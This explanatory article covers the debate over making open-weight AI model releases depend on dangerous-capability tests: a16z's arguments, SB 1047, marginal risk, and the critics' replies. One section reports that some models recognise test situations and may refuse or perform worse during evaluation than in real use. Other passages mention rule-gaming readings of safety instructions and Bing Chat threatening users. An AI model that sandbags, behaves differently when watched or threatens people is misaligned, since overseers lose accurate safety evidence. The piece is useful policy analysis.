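# Andreessen Horowitz's case against making the release of open AI models depend on safety tests, and the replies to it

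## The firm, the models and the tests in dispute

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm founded by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Since 2023 it has campaigned against laws that would make the release of an AI model depend on tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid. It objects most strongly to applying such laws to models that anyone can download. Safety researchers, some legislators and at least one large AI company want these tests to be compulsory. The dispute peaked in California in 2024, over a bill known as SB 1047. It was still going on in July 2026, when a16z signed an open letter defending downloadable models and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, set out his own position three days later.

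### What it means to publish a model's weights

A trained AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with all the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send questions and receive answers over the internet, without giving them access to the weights.

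Other developers publish the weights for anyone to copy. NVIDIA's July 2026 letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, describes open-weight models as ones that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run on their own infrastructure. a16z more often says "open source", a looser term. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, use it for a range of practices, from publishing only the weights to also publishing the training code and notes on the data. The difference hardly matters for safety testing, since the weights are released either way.

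A person with the weights can run the model without paying the developer or sending it any data. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. A hospital might do this to make a model better at reading medical notes, but the same technique can also train a model not to refuse dangerous requests. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, that a malicious user can switch off outside monitoring and filters, train away the model's internal safety behavior, and add harmful skills, all out of the developer's sight.

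A company that finds people misusing a closed model can tighten the filters, cut off accounts or withdraw the model. It loses these options once other people have downloaded a model's weights, and releasing a corrected version does not change the copies they already have. The two camps agree on this. a16z and the other signatories of the July letter conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

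Zhang cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If they were far weaker, it would matter less that their release cannot be undone.

### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Testers first specify who might do what, and with which resources. This matters because a model that would greatly help a lone amateur might be useless to a state laboratory. Zhang compared the published safety policies of twelve developers and found that they describe their imagined attackers in very uneven detail. The AI company Magic described a malicious actor with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing, who has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Other policies mention only "terrorists" or describe no attacker.

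The testers then choose tasks. These are stand-ins, because testers can't ask a model to help release a real pathogen. The cheapest kind is a set of questions that a computer can mark. One such set, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions from PhD-level virologists about the practical know-how of running a virus laboratory. In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and try to get dangerous help out of the model over a long exchange. In an uplift trial, which is designed like a medical trial, one group works with the model and a comparable group works without it. The difference between their results measures what the model added. In a trial of March 2026 that Zhang describes, researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley gave novices access to several leading models. These novices were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices who had only internet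 search. The tasks tested knowledge, though, rather than the ability to grow anything in a laboratory.

Testers next try to get the model to do its best, which they call elicitation. A model may refuse or botch a single plain request but eventually do what a patient attacker wants, so testers give it tools, refine the prompts and let it try many times. They have to judge how many tries to allow, because a model that fails a task five times may still succeed once in a hundred. Zhang points out that the right number depends on how much time and money the attacker is assumed to have. If the weights are open, testers also have to fine-tune the model themselves, because an attacker can. A test of the model as shipped relies on refusals that may be removed within a week of release.

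The score then needs a baseline, which is what the same person could already do with search engines, textbooks and existing models. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to that baseline. The score also needs a threshold, a level of danger fixed in advance that triggers some response. Magic's "substantial chance" is hard to apply because somebody must first turn it into a number or use their own judgment.

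OpenAI went through these steps in August 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. According to Zhang, the company examined how well the models resisted tampering. On a test of tacit biological knowledge and troubleshooting, the larger model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. The best models on the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Open-weight models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about as well as gpt-oss and were already free to download, so gpt-oss appeared to add little to what was available, even if its score looked alarming next to the estimate for experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add some new biological risk, and went ahead.

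That last step, the decision, is separate from the measurement. Most large developers now have voluntary policies under which they make the decision themselves, following rules of the form "if the model can do this, then we will do that".

### When a release depends on the result

A law can require safety tests without making a model's release depend on the results. Much of the existing regulation that Zhang surveys works this way. California's later statute SB 53, for instance, requires frontier developers to share how they govern and reduce risk. An evaluation-gated release is stricter because the developer may release the model only if its results stay below a set level of danger, or if its safeguards are judged adequate to the danger found.

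The developer of a closed model can admit verified customers and keep everyone else out, roughly as Anthropic did in 2026 with Mythos, a model whose hacking skills worried the company. Publishing weights is much closer to a yes-or-no choice, and a mistaken release cannot be undone. The decision to release an open model therefore depends more heavily on the safety test, even though the test has the same margin of error.

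Some advocates of making release depend on safety tests stress that this is different from banning open models. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning such models. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight*, reported that Amodei does want measures that include mandatory safety testing.

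### SB 1047

The fullest attempt to make the release of AI models depend on safety tests under American state law came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. In its final form, his bill applied to "covered models", whose training both took more than 10^26 arithmetical operations and cost more than $100 million. The bill also applied to developers who fine-tuned a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, compared the operation count, which measures effort, to the amount of steel in a car, which is a poor guide to what the car can do.

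Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out a testing procedure and explain how that procedure dealt with changes people might make to the model after training, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. This was the hard part for an open-weight developer, who had to test for what strangers might later do with the model.

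Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The main examples were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The developer had to record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care over safeguards. It could not make the model available if there was still an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable a critical harm.

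The bill named no test or passing score, and it did not require a state office to approve each release. The developer applied the standard, and the Attorney General could sue if the developer broke the rules. The wording of the standard therefore mattered a great deal. An earlier version required protocols that would provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, a phrase that a16z (2024) attacked as vague in a letter to Wiener that August. The final version required "reasonable care" instead.

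The state Senate first passed the bill in May 2024 by 32 votes to 1, and the opposition grew loud after that. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, listed the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the supporters. The opponents included a16z, the startup incubator Y Combinator, much of Big Tech, and the prominent researchers Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Amodei said in June 2024 that the regulation came too early, but two years later he called for compulsory testing. Both houses passed the final text at the end of August 2024.

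Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, as a16z had wanted, though his reasons differed somewhat from the firm's. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with "those who say there's no problem here to solve".

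### Who speaks for a16z

The firm has a direct financial interest in the question. In its August 2024 letter, it reported holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms and described itself as a leading investor in open-source AI developers. It repeated that description in *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025).

Besides Andreessen, three people make most of the firm's argument. Martin Casado, a general partner, was among the most forceful opponents of SB 1047. Brice (2024) reported in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation* that Casado later told an audience that as a venture capitalist he clearly had a bias and should not have been driving the conversation. Anjney Midha, also a general partner at the time, explained the firm's objections to founders. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer, signed the letter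 to Wiener. By February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz’s Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026), senior White House officials and Republican congressional aides regularly called a16z before anyone else outside government when weighing moves that could affect tech companies' AI plans.

The firm's main statements run as follows:

- **June 2023:** Andreessen published an essay on AI and its supposed dangers.
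- **27 March 2024:** The firm filed a comment on open weights with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency.
- **19 June 2024:** Midha's interview on SB 1047 appeared.
- **Late June 2024:** The firm issued an open letter against the bill.
- **5 July 2024:** Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, announced that the firm would back or oppose politicians according to their stance on startups.
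- **2 August 2024:** Ramaswamy wrote to Wiener.
- **Also in 2024:** Casado published an article on marginal risk.
- **6 September 2025:** Perault and McCune (2025), in *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, the firm's heads of AI policy and government affairs, applied that program to AI.
- **December 2025:** The firm released *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which Timewell (2026) describes as a policy framework for Congress.
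- **20 January 2026:** Casado discussed the regulation of AI on the firm's podcast, in an episode that StationLM lists under that date.
- **28 April 2026:** Ramaswamy and Matt Perault published their statement on open source.
- **24 July 2026:** The firm signed the open letter on open weights.

Three claims recur in these statements. The first is that the danger is speculative and that the tests for it are not good enough to base legal requirements on. These points need separate answers, since a danger can be real and still hard to measure. The second claim is that only marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do, justifies new rules. The third is that the law should punish people who misuse AI, which a16z prefers to regulating the models.

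## Whether the danger can be tested and the tests trusted

### The claim that the danger is speculative

Andreessen (2023) made the firm's fullest case that the danger is speculative in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay published that June. He discussed five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He dismissed the first four and accepted the last.

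He answered the first fear by arguing that AI, unlike animals, has not been through billions of years of evolution that prepared it to fight for survival. He described it as mathematics and code, running on computers that people build, own and control. Since it isn't alive, he argued, it has no wants or goals, so it can't want to kill anyone, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He called the opposite view a "category error", the mistake of ascribing to one kind of thing a property that only another kind can have.

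He also criticized the method of people who feared AI, asking "What is the testable hypothesis?", what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He said they mostly answered that he couldn't prove that what they feared wouldn't happen.

Much of the passage is about the people who have this fear. Andreessen wrote that some of them earn their living as "doomers" and that the movement had become an apocalypse cult. Even if he was right about them, AI could still be dangerous. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who published the essay with his own marginal notes, raised this objection even though he sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone.

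Fortune (2023) reported later that month that Andreessen thought AI might be the most powerful technology ever invented but was still just a "technical development" that responds to prompts. A year later, Midha made the same argument in the debate over SB 1047, calling the safety concerns "largely science fiction and theoretical". He thought it highly unlikely that models would go rogue and produce weapons of mass destruction, and he described models as neutral tools, like databases.

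### Goals without life

The weak step in Andreessen's argument is the one from "not alive" to "no goals". Christoph Janz, another venture capitalist, attacked it the following week in Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*. He agreed with everything Andreessen had written about the benefits of AI but called the "not alive" sentence a bundle of questionable assumptions. He gave the well-known example of an AI told to produce as many paperclips as possible. If it is powerful enough and nothing restrains it, it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips, and it needs no hatred or survival instinct to do so.

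Unlike the imaginary paperclip machine, Deep Blue was real. IBM's chess program wasn't alive and had no desires in the human sense, yet it chose moves that led towards checkmate, and it beat Garry Kasparov. Andreessen could correctly reply that the goal belonged to IBM's engineers, but this helps his case less than it seems to.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, wrote that an AI's capabilities and intentions matter to whether it is dangerous, and that consciousness may not matter at all. The simplest way for an AI to get a dangerous goal is for a person to give it one, but a harmless goal can also lead to trouble. Suppose that developers give a system a main goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. This works if the system can reach the goal under every reading of the rule. Otherwise,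 a capable system is likely to find a reading that satisfies the letter of the rule but defeats its purpose, much as a company's lawyers do with a statute. Bengio added that engineers design how a system learns but don't directly design what it does.

Jacobs made a more modest point against the claim that people control AI. Chatbots have invented court decisions and insisted that they were real, though nobody designed them to do so.

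Andreessen gave little reason to rule out an AI takeover beyond the fact that machines aren't alive. These replies show that this reason fails, though none of them shows that a takeover is likely.

### What a test can falsify

His demand for a testable hypothesis is more reasonable, and dangerous-capability evaluations partly meet it. They can test the claim that novices who use a given model do better on biosecurity tasks than novices who have only internet search. The March 2026 trial would have counted against this claim if the two groups had scored alike, but they didn't. A threshold fixed in advance also gives a rough answer to the question of how anyone would know that a danger zone was near.

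The risk of an AI takeover is harder to test. Testers can check for abilities that a takeover would require, such as breaking into computer systems, but no test shows whether a future system would use them to take over. Bengio conceded that nobody has a quantitative model of this risk comparable to climate scientists' models of the climate. The best available numbers come from asking experts. He cited a December 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-scale harm at 5%, but wrote that policy cannot be based on such figures alone.

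Andreessen and Bengio disagree mostly about who bears the burden of proof, and a better experiment wouldn't settle that. Andreessen wants evidence of danger before governments act. Bengio thinks that when the possible loss is this large, the people who see no cause for worry should provide very strong evidence.

But most tests before release check whether an AI would help a person do serious harm, not whether it will turn on humanity. This is the one risk that Andreessen accepted as real. He had "no question" that criminals, terrorists and hostile states would find AI useful. SB 1047 covered harms that a model "enabled" as well as those it caused. A terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen already has a motive, so the danger doesn't depend on whether the model is alive.

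Midha similarly conceded that AI might let attackers work faster and on a larger scale, though he thought their methods would stay the same. His examples were tailored scam messages, deepfakes and misinformation, and he didn't mention biological weapons there. Both men still opposed regulating models because they wanted the law to go after the attackers. That is a separate argument, and calling the danger science fiction doesn't support it.

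### Proving a negative

Someone who takes the danger seriously could still share Midha's complaint about the tests themselves. He told founders that SB 1047 required developers to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous purposes it listed. He called this standard impossible to meet, asking how a developer can "prove a negative" when the criteria keep changing.

He had misdescribed the bill. *Lies and deception* (2024), an article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, pointed out that the bill then called for "reasonable assurance", which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The article is openly hostile to Andreessen Horowitz, but the firm quoted the same definition in its August letter to Wiener (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024). It objected that, beyond ruling out a requirement of certainty, the bill gave no guidance on what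 the phrase meant. Within two months the complaint had changed from "impossible" to "vague". Vagueness was the fairer charge, though courts routinely apply words like "reasonable". The final bill used "reasonable care", a lower and more familiar standard.

Midha's point does hold in a weaker form, because a test that finds no danger doesn't prove there is none. Suppose a model can complete some dangerous task once in every thousand tries. A tester who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing only failures. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success, and needs only one if they can recognise it. More testing makes it less likely that the tester will miss the danger, but never rules it out. A law that required proof of safety would therefore ban every model, while under a law that requires reasonable care, developers can be judged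 on how many attempts they made and whether that number suited the attacker in question.

### The missing standards

Andreessen Horowitz raised a stronger objection in its August letter, writing that the field lacked "standardized metrics and benchmarks" for AI safety across industries and uses, which would make audits hard for both auditors and companies. Much of this was true, and some of it still is. SB 1047 did not specify a test, so two careful companies could test the same model against different imagined attackers and reach opposite decisions. A court would then have little basis for deciding which company had been careless.

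Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, replied that the large developers already did these tests and had publicly committed to them, and that his bill made the commitment law. He stressed that the bill required an evaluation before release, not a license. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the tests are worthless, since the companies relied on them for their own decisions. It is a weaker reply to the point about standards, because a company can change its own testing policy if it proves unworkable but has no such freedom under a law that the Attorney General can sue to enforce.

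Wiener also relied on test results. He defended the bill's computing threshold partly by arguing that testers had already examined the public models of the day, all below the threshold, for highly hazardous capabilities. If a clean result is no evidence that a model is safe, that part of his case fails as well.

The lack of standards is a good reason not to write a pass mark into a statute, but a poorer reason to have no legal duty to test, because standards tend to develop when somebody needs them. Bengio suggested that regulators rely on non-profit organisations that would compete to build better capability evaluations. He also pointed to American aviation law, which sets broad principles and lets the regulator adapt them as risks change. Wiener wrote on 1 July that he had asked a16z for alternative wording and had received no detailed proposal. The firm's reply in August listed the bill's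 ambiguities and offered no replacement text.

a16z also argues that openness itself makes testing better. In the August letter Andreessen Horowitz wrote that governments, regulators and the public can evaluate open models more transparently than closed ones. The signatories of the July 2026 letter made the same case in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison: a broad community can examine open-weight models, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They are right that outsiders can do things with the weights that they can't do through a company's website. The trouble is timing. If the outsiders find something dangerous after publication, the weights are already out. Developers could get much of the benefit earlier by giving trusted researchers controlled access before release, which Bengio proposed.

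### The "black box" letter

Researchers would depend much less on these tests if they could look inside a model and see what it can do. In November 2023, a16z told President Biden that the main obstacle to doing so was gone.

The letter responded to President Biden's executive order on AI. Its signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta. McNamara (2023), who also signed it, summarised it in *Open Source AI* as arguing that the order's broad definitions would stifle open-source AI, which lets anyone find and fix flaws. One sentence of the letter addressed the "black box" problem, that people can't see the logic behind a model's conclusions. In it, the signatories told Biden that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models.

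The claim was false. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to find out which computations inside a network produce its behavior. *Lies and deception* quotes him calling the claim "massively against the scientific consensus". He also said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known it was false, according to *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the companion site to a book that opposes building superhuman AI. The firm had made the same claim to the British Parliament, and Casado had made it at a US Senate forum.

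Casado later acknowledged that the statement wasn't true, but *Lies and deception* noted that months afterward he still had it pinned to the top of his Twitter page. Carmack said that he hadn't proofread the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect", though he didn't care much about the issue. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, there was no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

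*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), published more than a year after the letter, is a long paper about problems that remained unsolved. Nanda was one of its more than twenty authors, who came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and elsewhere. Amodei has called working out what models are thinking a task "of overriding importance", which suggests he considers it unfinished.

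The field has made progress, and open weights have helped. Late in 2024 the research lab Transluce studied why a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1, ranked 9.11 as bigger than 9.9. The researchers found that the parts of the network most active during the answer were linked to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. As a date or a verse number, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. However, explaining one wrong answer falls far short of certifying that a model can't help with a weapon.

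Deep Blue's engineers could say what every number in the program meant, so they could reason about positions they had never tried. People who test a language model can mostly only sample its behavior, so Midha's worry about proving a negative has some merit. That limit also makes the firm's two positions hard to reconcile. If researchers had solved the black-box problem in 2023, developers in 2024 would have had a good way to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability.

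### Which way the errors run

A test can miss a danger or raise a false alarm, and these two errors have opposite implications for the law.

A test can miss a danger if the model behaves differently when tested. Since 2025, AI developers have reported that some models note in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. Such a model might refuse a request or do a task badly during the evaluation but not in real use, so its results would look too safe. This is a reason to distrust a pass, to be more cautious about release, and not to let a developer use a pass as a complete legal defence. Testers can reduce the problem by training the model directly on the dangerous task, which probably makes it less able to hold back.

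A test describes a model as it is on the day of the test, using the tools and techniques available then. Bengio warned that fine-tuning an open model could bring out dangerous capabilities after release, when the developer can no longer fix it. A developer can fine-tune the model before release to see what happens, but can't try everything that other people will think of over the following years. Supporters of release tests conclude that a safety margin is needed, while a16z concludes that the developer shouldn't be blamed. They can both be right, because how cautious to be before release is a separate question from who should be liable for harm afterwards.

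The tests predict real harm weakly, mostly because a high score can overstate the danger. The novices in the March 2026 trial didn't have to obtain a pathogen, keep it alive or spread it, and any of those steps might have defeated them. A law that relied on a high score could therefore hold back a useful model needlessly. This is the best evidence for a16z's view that the tests aren't yet reliable enough for a law to depend on them much. But a written test can also understate the danger, because it can miss help that matters only in a laboratory, such as working out why an experiment failed.

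An invented example shows how these errors combine. Suppose that 10% of new models are dangerous, and that a test catches 70% of those but also flags 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, the test flags 70 dangerous ones and 180 harmless ones, and it passes 30 dangerous ones and 720 harmless ones. A pass cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to 4%, so even this poor test gives the developer some information. But if a law blocked every flagged model, 72% of the models it blocked would be harmless.

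Given these numbers, it makes sense to respond to a flag with further tests and stronger safeguards before deciding on a ban. Whether a 4% chance of danger is acceptable depends on how bad the harm would be and whether the developer can undo the release. A developer can withdraw a closed model but not published weights, so the same test result justifies less confidence in releasing an open model than a closed one.

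## Marginal risk as the standard for restricting a release

Andreessen Horowitz's second claim is that only marginal risk justifies new rules. Marginal risk is how much a model's release would add to what people can already do. Even a perfect test would not measure this, because it would show only what the model can do.

### Casado's rule

Casado (2024) made this argument in Fortune on 14 December 2024, eleven weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. a16z reposted the article two days later as *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*. Casado wrote that lawmakers should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". He added that discussion of those risks was still mostly about "research questions and hypotheticals".

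He pointed out that decades of computer policy already apply to AI systems. In his view, some of it had worked, including the American task force on internet crimes against children and the extension of lawful wiretapping to computers, but attempts to put backdoors into phones and encryption had always failed and might have weakened security. He expected new AI rules to fail too, unless AI materially changed marginal risk.

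He also cited past false alarms. Many people had called GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, too dangerous to release. He wrote that companies had since run far more powerful models for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". People had also warned that deepfakes would skew the 2024 presidential election, but he hadn't seen one meaningful example.

GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, but it is weak evidence about models with abilities that GPT-2 lacked. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against treating the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as evidence of safety. That is slightly too strong, since years without such misuse are some evidence about the models available then, though poor evidence about the next model. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine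 successful launches before the disaster of 1986.

### Two meanings of marginal risk

Casado defined marginal risk as "a new class of risk" that a new technology introduces and that requires a fundamental change in policy, and his example was the internet worm. Researchers use the term for the additional risk that a release creates, whether or not the type of harm is new. If an AI model doubled the number of successful ransomware attacks on hospitals, researchers would call that a large marginal risk, but it might not count under Casado's definition because ransomware is an old threat. His rule about risk "relative to existing computer systems" is closer to the researchers' meaning. The article therefore contains two standards, and the one that requires a new class of risk is much harder to meet.

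The fullest version of the researchers' idea came ten months earlier, from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. In its simplest form:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's probability multiplied by its severity. For example, if an attack that would kill 1,000 people had a 1% chance of happening each year, the expected harm would be ten deaths a year. If a release raised that chance to 1.1%, its marginal risk would be one expected death a year. The harm without the release is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had kept the weights private. Marginal risk can also be negative, if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

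Both sides accept the concept of marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review that many governments backed, described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged on that basis.

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for assessing marginal risk. An analyst names the threat and the attacker, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defenses. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, asks how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete. They stressed that this didn't make the studies wrong, only insufficient on their own to show added risk.

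They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. They judged it low for the automated detection of software flaws, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. But they judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open models let people with no expertise make such images of a specific person, and there were already victims.

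So Casado was already wrong about one kind of harm when he called the risk hypothetical. He could fairly answer that SB 1047 dealt with mass casualties and attacks on infrastructure, for which there was much less evidence.

Kapoor and colleagues also warned that their method isn't a complete framework for deciding whether to release a model. It provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

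### The experts Casado cited

Casado wrote that a respected group of experts, whom he did not name, shared his view of the evidence. He very probably meant the seventeen researchers who had signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that September. A few days before Casado wrote this, Fortune (2024) reported that he had appeared on stage with one of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song.

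Their statement supports him in part. The signatories asked for "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy", and they recommended studying the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. But they expected much more powerful and risky models in the near future. They wanted early warning of them, including rigorous laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and thought transparency requirements for advanced models would help.

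This is a reason to hesitate over a law that blocks releases, but not over producing the evidence. Bommasani later told Stanford HAI that policy can speed up the production of evidence so that the lack of it doesn't paralyze lawmakers.

### A baseline that rises

A marginal-risk standard can allow small increases in risk to add up. In another hypothetical example, the yearly chance of some catastrophe starts at 1%, and a regulator allows any release that adds less than 0.2 percentage points. Ten developers then release models one after another, each slightly more capable than the last and each adding 0.1 points. The regulator allows all ten, and the yearly chance rises to 2%.

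| Release | Yearly risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 | 1.3% | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

Ten releases can each pass a marginal-risk test and together double the risk, even if the regulator judges every case correctly, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises this objection, noting that small increases can compound into a large one even if each looks acceptable.

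The regulator could instead measure every release against the risk at the start, and would then stop the process at the second model. Defenders of Casado's position can reasonably reply that blocking that model would avoid only 0.1 points and would hold its developer responsible for risk that somebody else had created. If people can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one prevents almost nothing. California also has little legal power over DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance led by the United States, believed it was no longer possible to keep powerful hacking abilities from malicious users.

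The reply is weakest for the first open model to reach a new level of danger, since nothing equivalent is available yet. It also doesn't reduce the total risk, so a government that looks only at marginal risk could approve every release without ever deciding whether it accepts their combined risk.

Marginal risk also depends on the choice of baseline. An open model that is less capable than the best closed models seems to add little risk when testers compare it with them, but the company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse and cut off users. Kapoor and colleagues reply that those safeguards also fail, so nobody should assume that a closed release is safe.

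Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, instead use marginal risk to decide how much testing a model needs. Their framework comes from the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes the open-weight GLM models. A release that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far behind them needs only a simplified evaluation. By their account, Z.AI released the full weights of GLM-5.3 only after vetted security partners had examined the model and its safety evaluations were complete. At least one leading open model's release has therefore waited for tests that no American law required.

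Tse and colleagues also report that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with a baseline, nearly three years after Kapoor and colleagues made the same complaint. Without that comparison, neither critics nor developers can show how much risk a release adds. Under Casado's rule, this favors developers, because the law stays as it is until somebody makes the comparison.

### How much evidence a law needs

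Casper and colleagues quote Casado's rule and argue that waiting for evidence can stop it from appearing. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down the dangers of their products, because those documents can cause them to lose a lawsuit.

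They also compare calls for evidence-based AI policy with the tobacco industry's long campaign for more research. The comparison shows that an industry can use such calls to delay regulation, but not that Casado is wrong, since people also ask for evidence when the evidence really is poor. They make a more specific complaint about the experts' statement, which didn't disclose that five of its seventeen authors, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had ties to for-profit companies.

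Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list fifteen measures, including registration of advanced models, risk assessments by developers and outsiders, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully adopted one of them, a government institute for AI, by February 2025.

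SB 1047 contained both a process rule, the duty to test models and record the results, and a substantive rule, the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The argument from missing evidence supports the duty to test far better than it supports the ban. Supporters of the ban need a further argument, and for open models, that argument is that nobody can undo a release.

They also need to settle what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes modeling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as observed harm. On that view, test results could meet a demanding standard before anyone is hurt. If only observed harm counts, Casado's rule allows a law only after harm has occurred.

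Defenders reply that regulation also does harm. In notes to its podcast with Casado, a16z argued that uncertainty about the rules was already discouraging open releases, favoring large companies over startups and pushing developers towards Chinese models. Like Wiener, Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about burdens by pointing to promises that large developers had already made. That offers little reassurance to startups that have made no such promises, although SB 1047's cost threshold would have exempted most startups.

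### What developers and testers have measured

Since Casado's article, researchers have quantified some of the risks he called hypothetical. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the study that helped OpenAI decide to release gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made versions of the larger gpt-oss model that were as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to represent what a skilled attacker with millions of dollars of computing might produce. They then compared these versions with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and with leading open models.

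In biology, the worst-case version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It also clearly outscored the other open models on questions about mistakes in real laboratory procedures. In hacking, no version of gpt-oss outperformed o3. On the hardest exercises, attacks on simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints.

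OpenAI was evaluating its own model in this study. Wallace and colleagues didn't prepare worst-case versions of the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added beyond them. They may also have missed some of gpt-oss's abilities, because their training data was limited and their tools were simple.

The study counts against the claim that marginal risk is only a matter for speculation, since a developer estimated it before a release. It found a small added risk in biology, which fits Casado's view that most releases need no restriction. But Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of small increases made open models dangerous.

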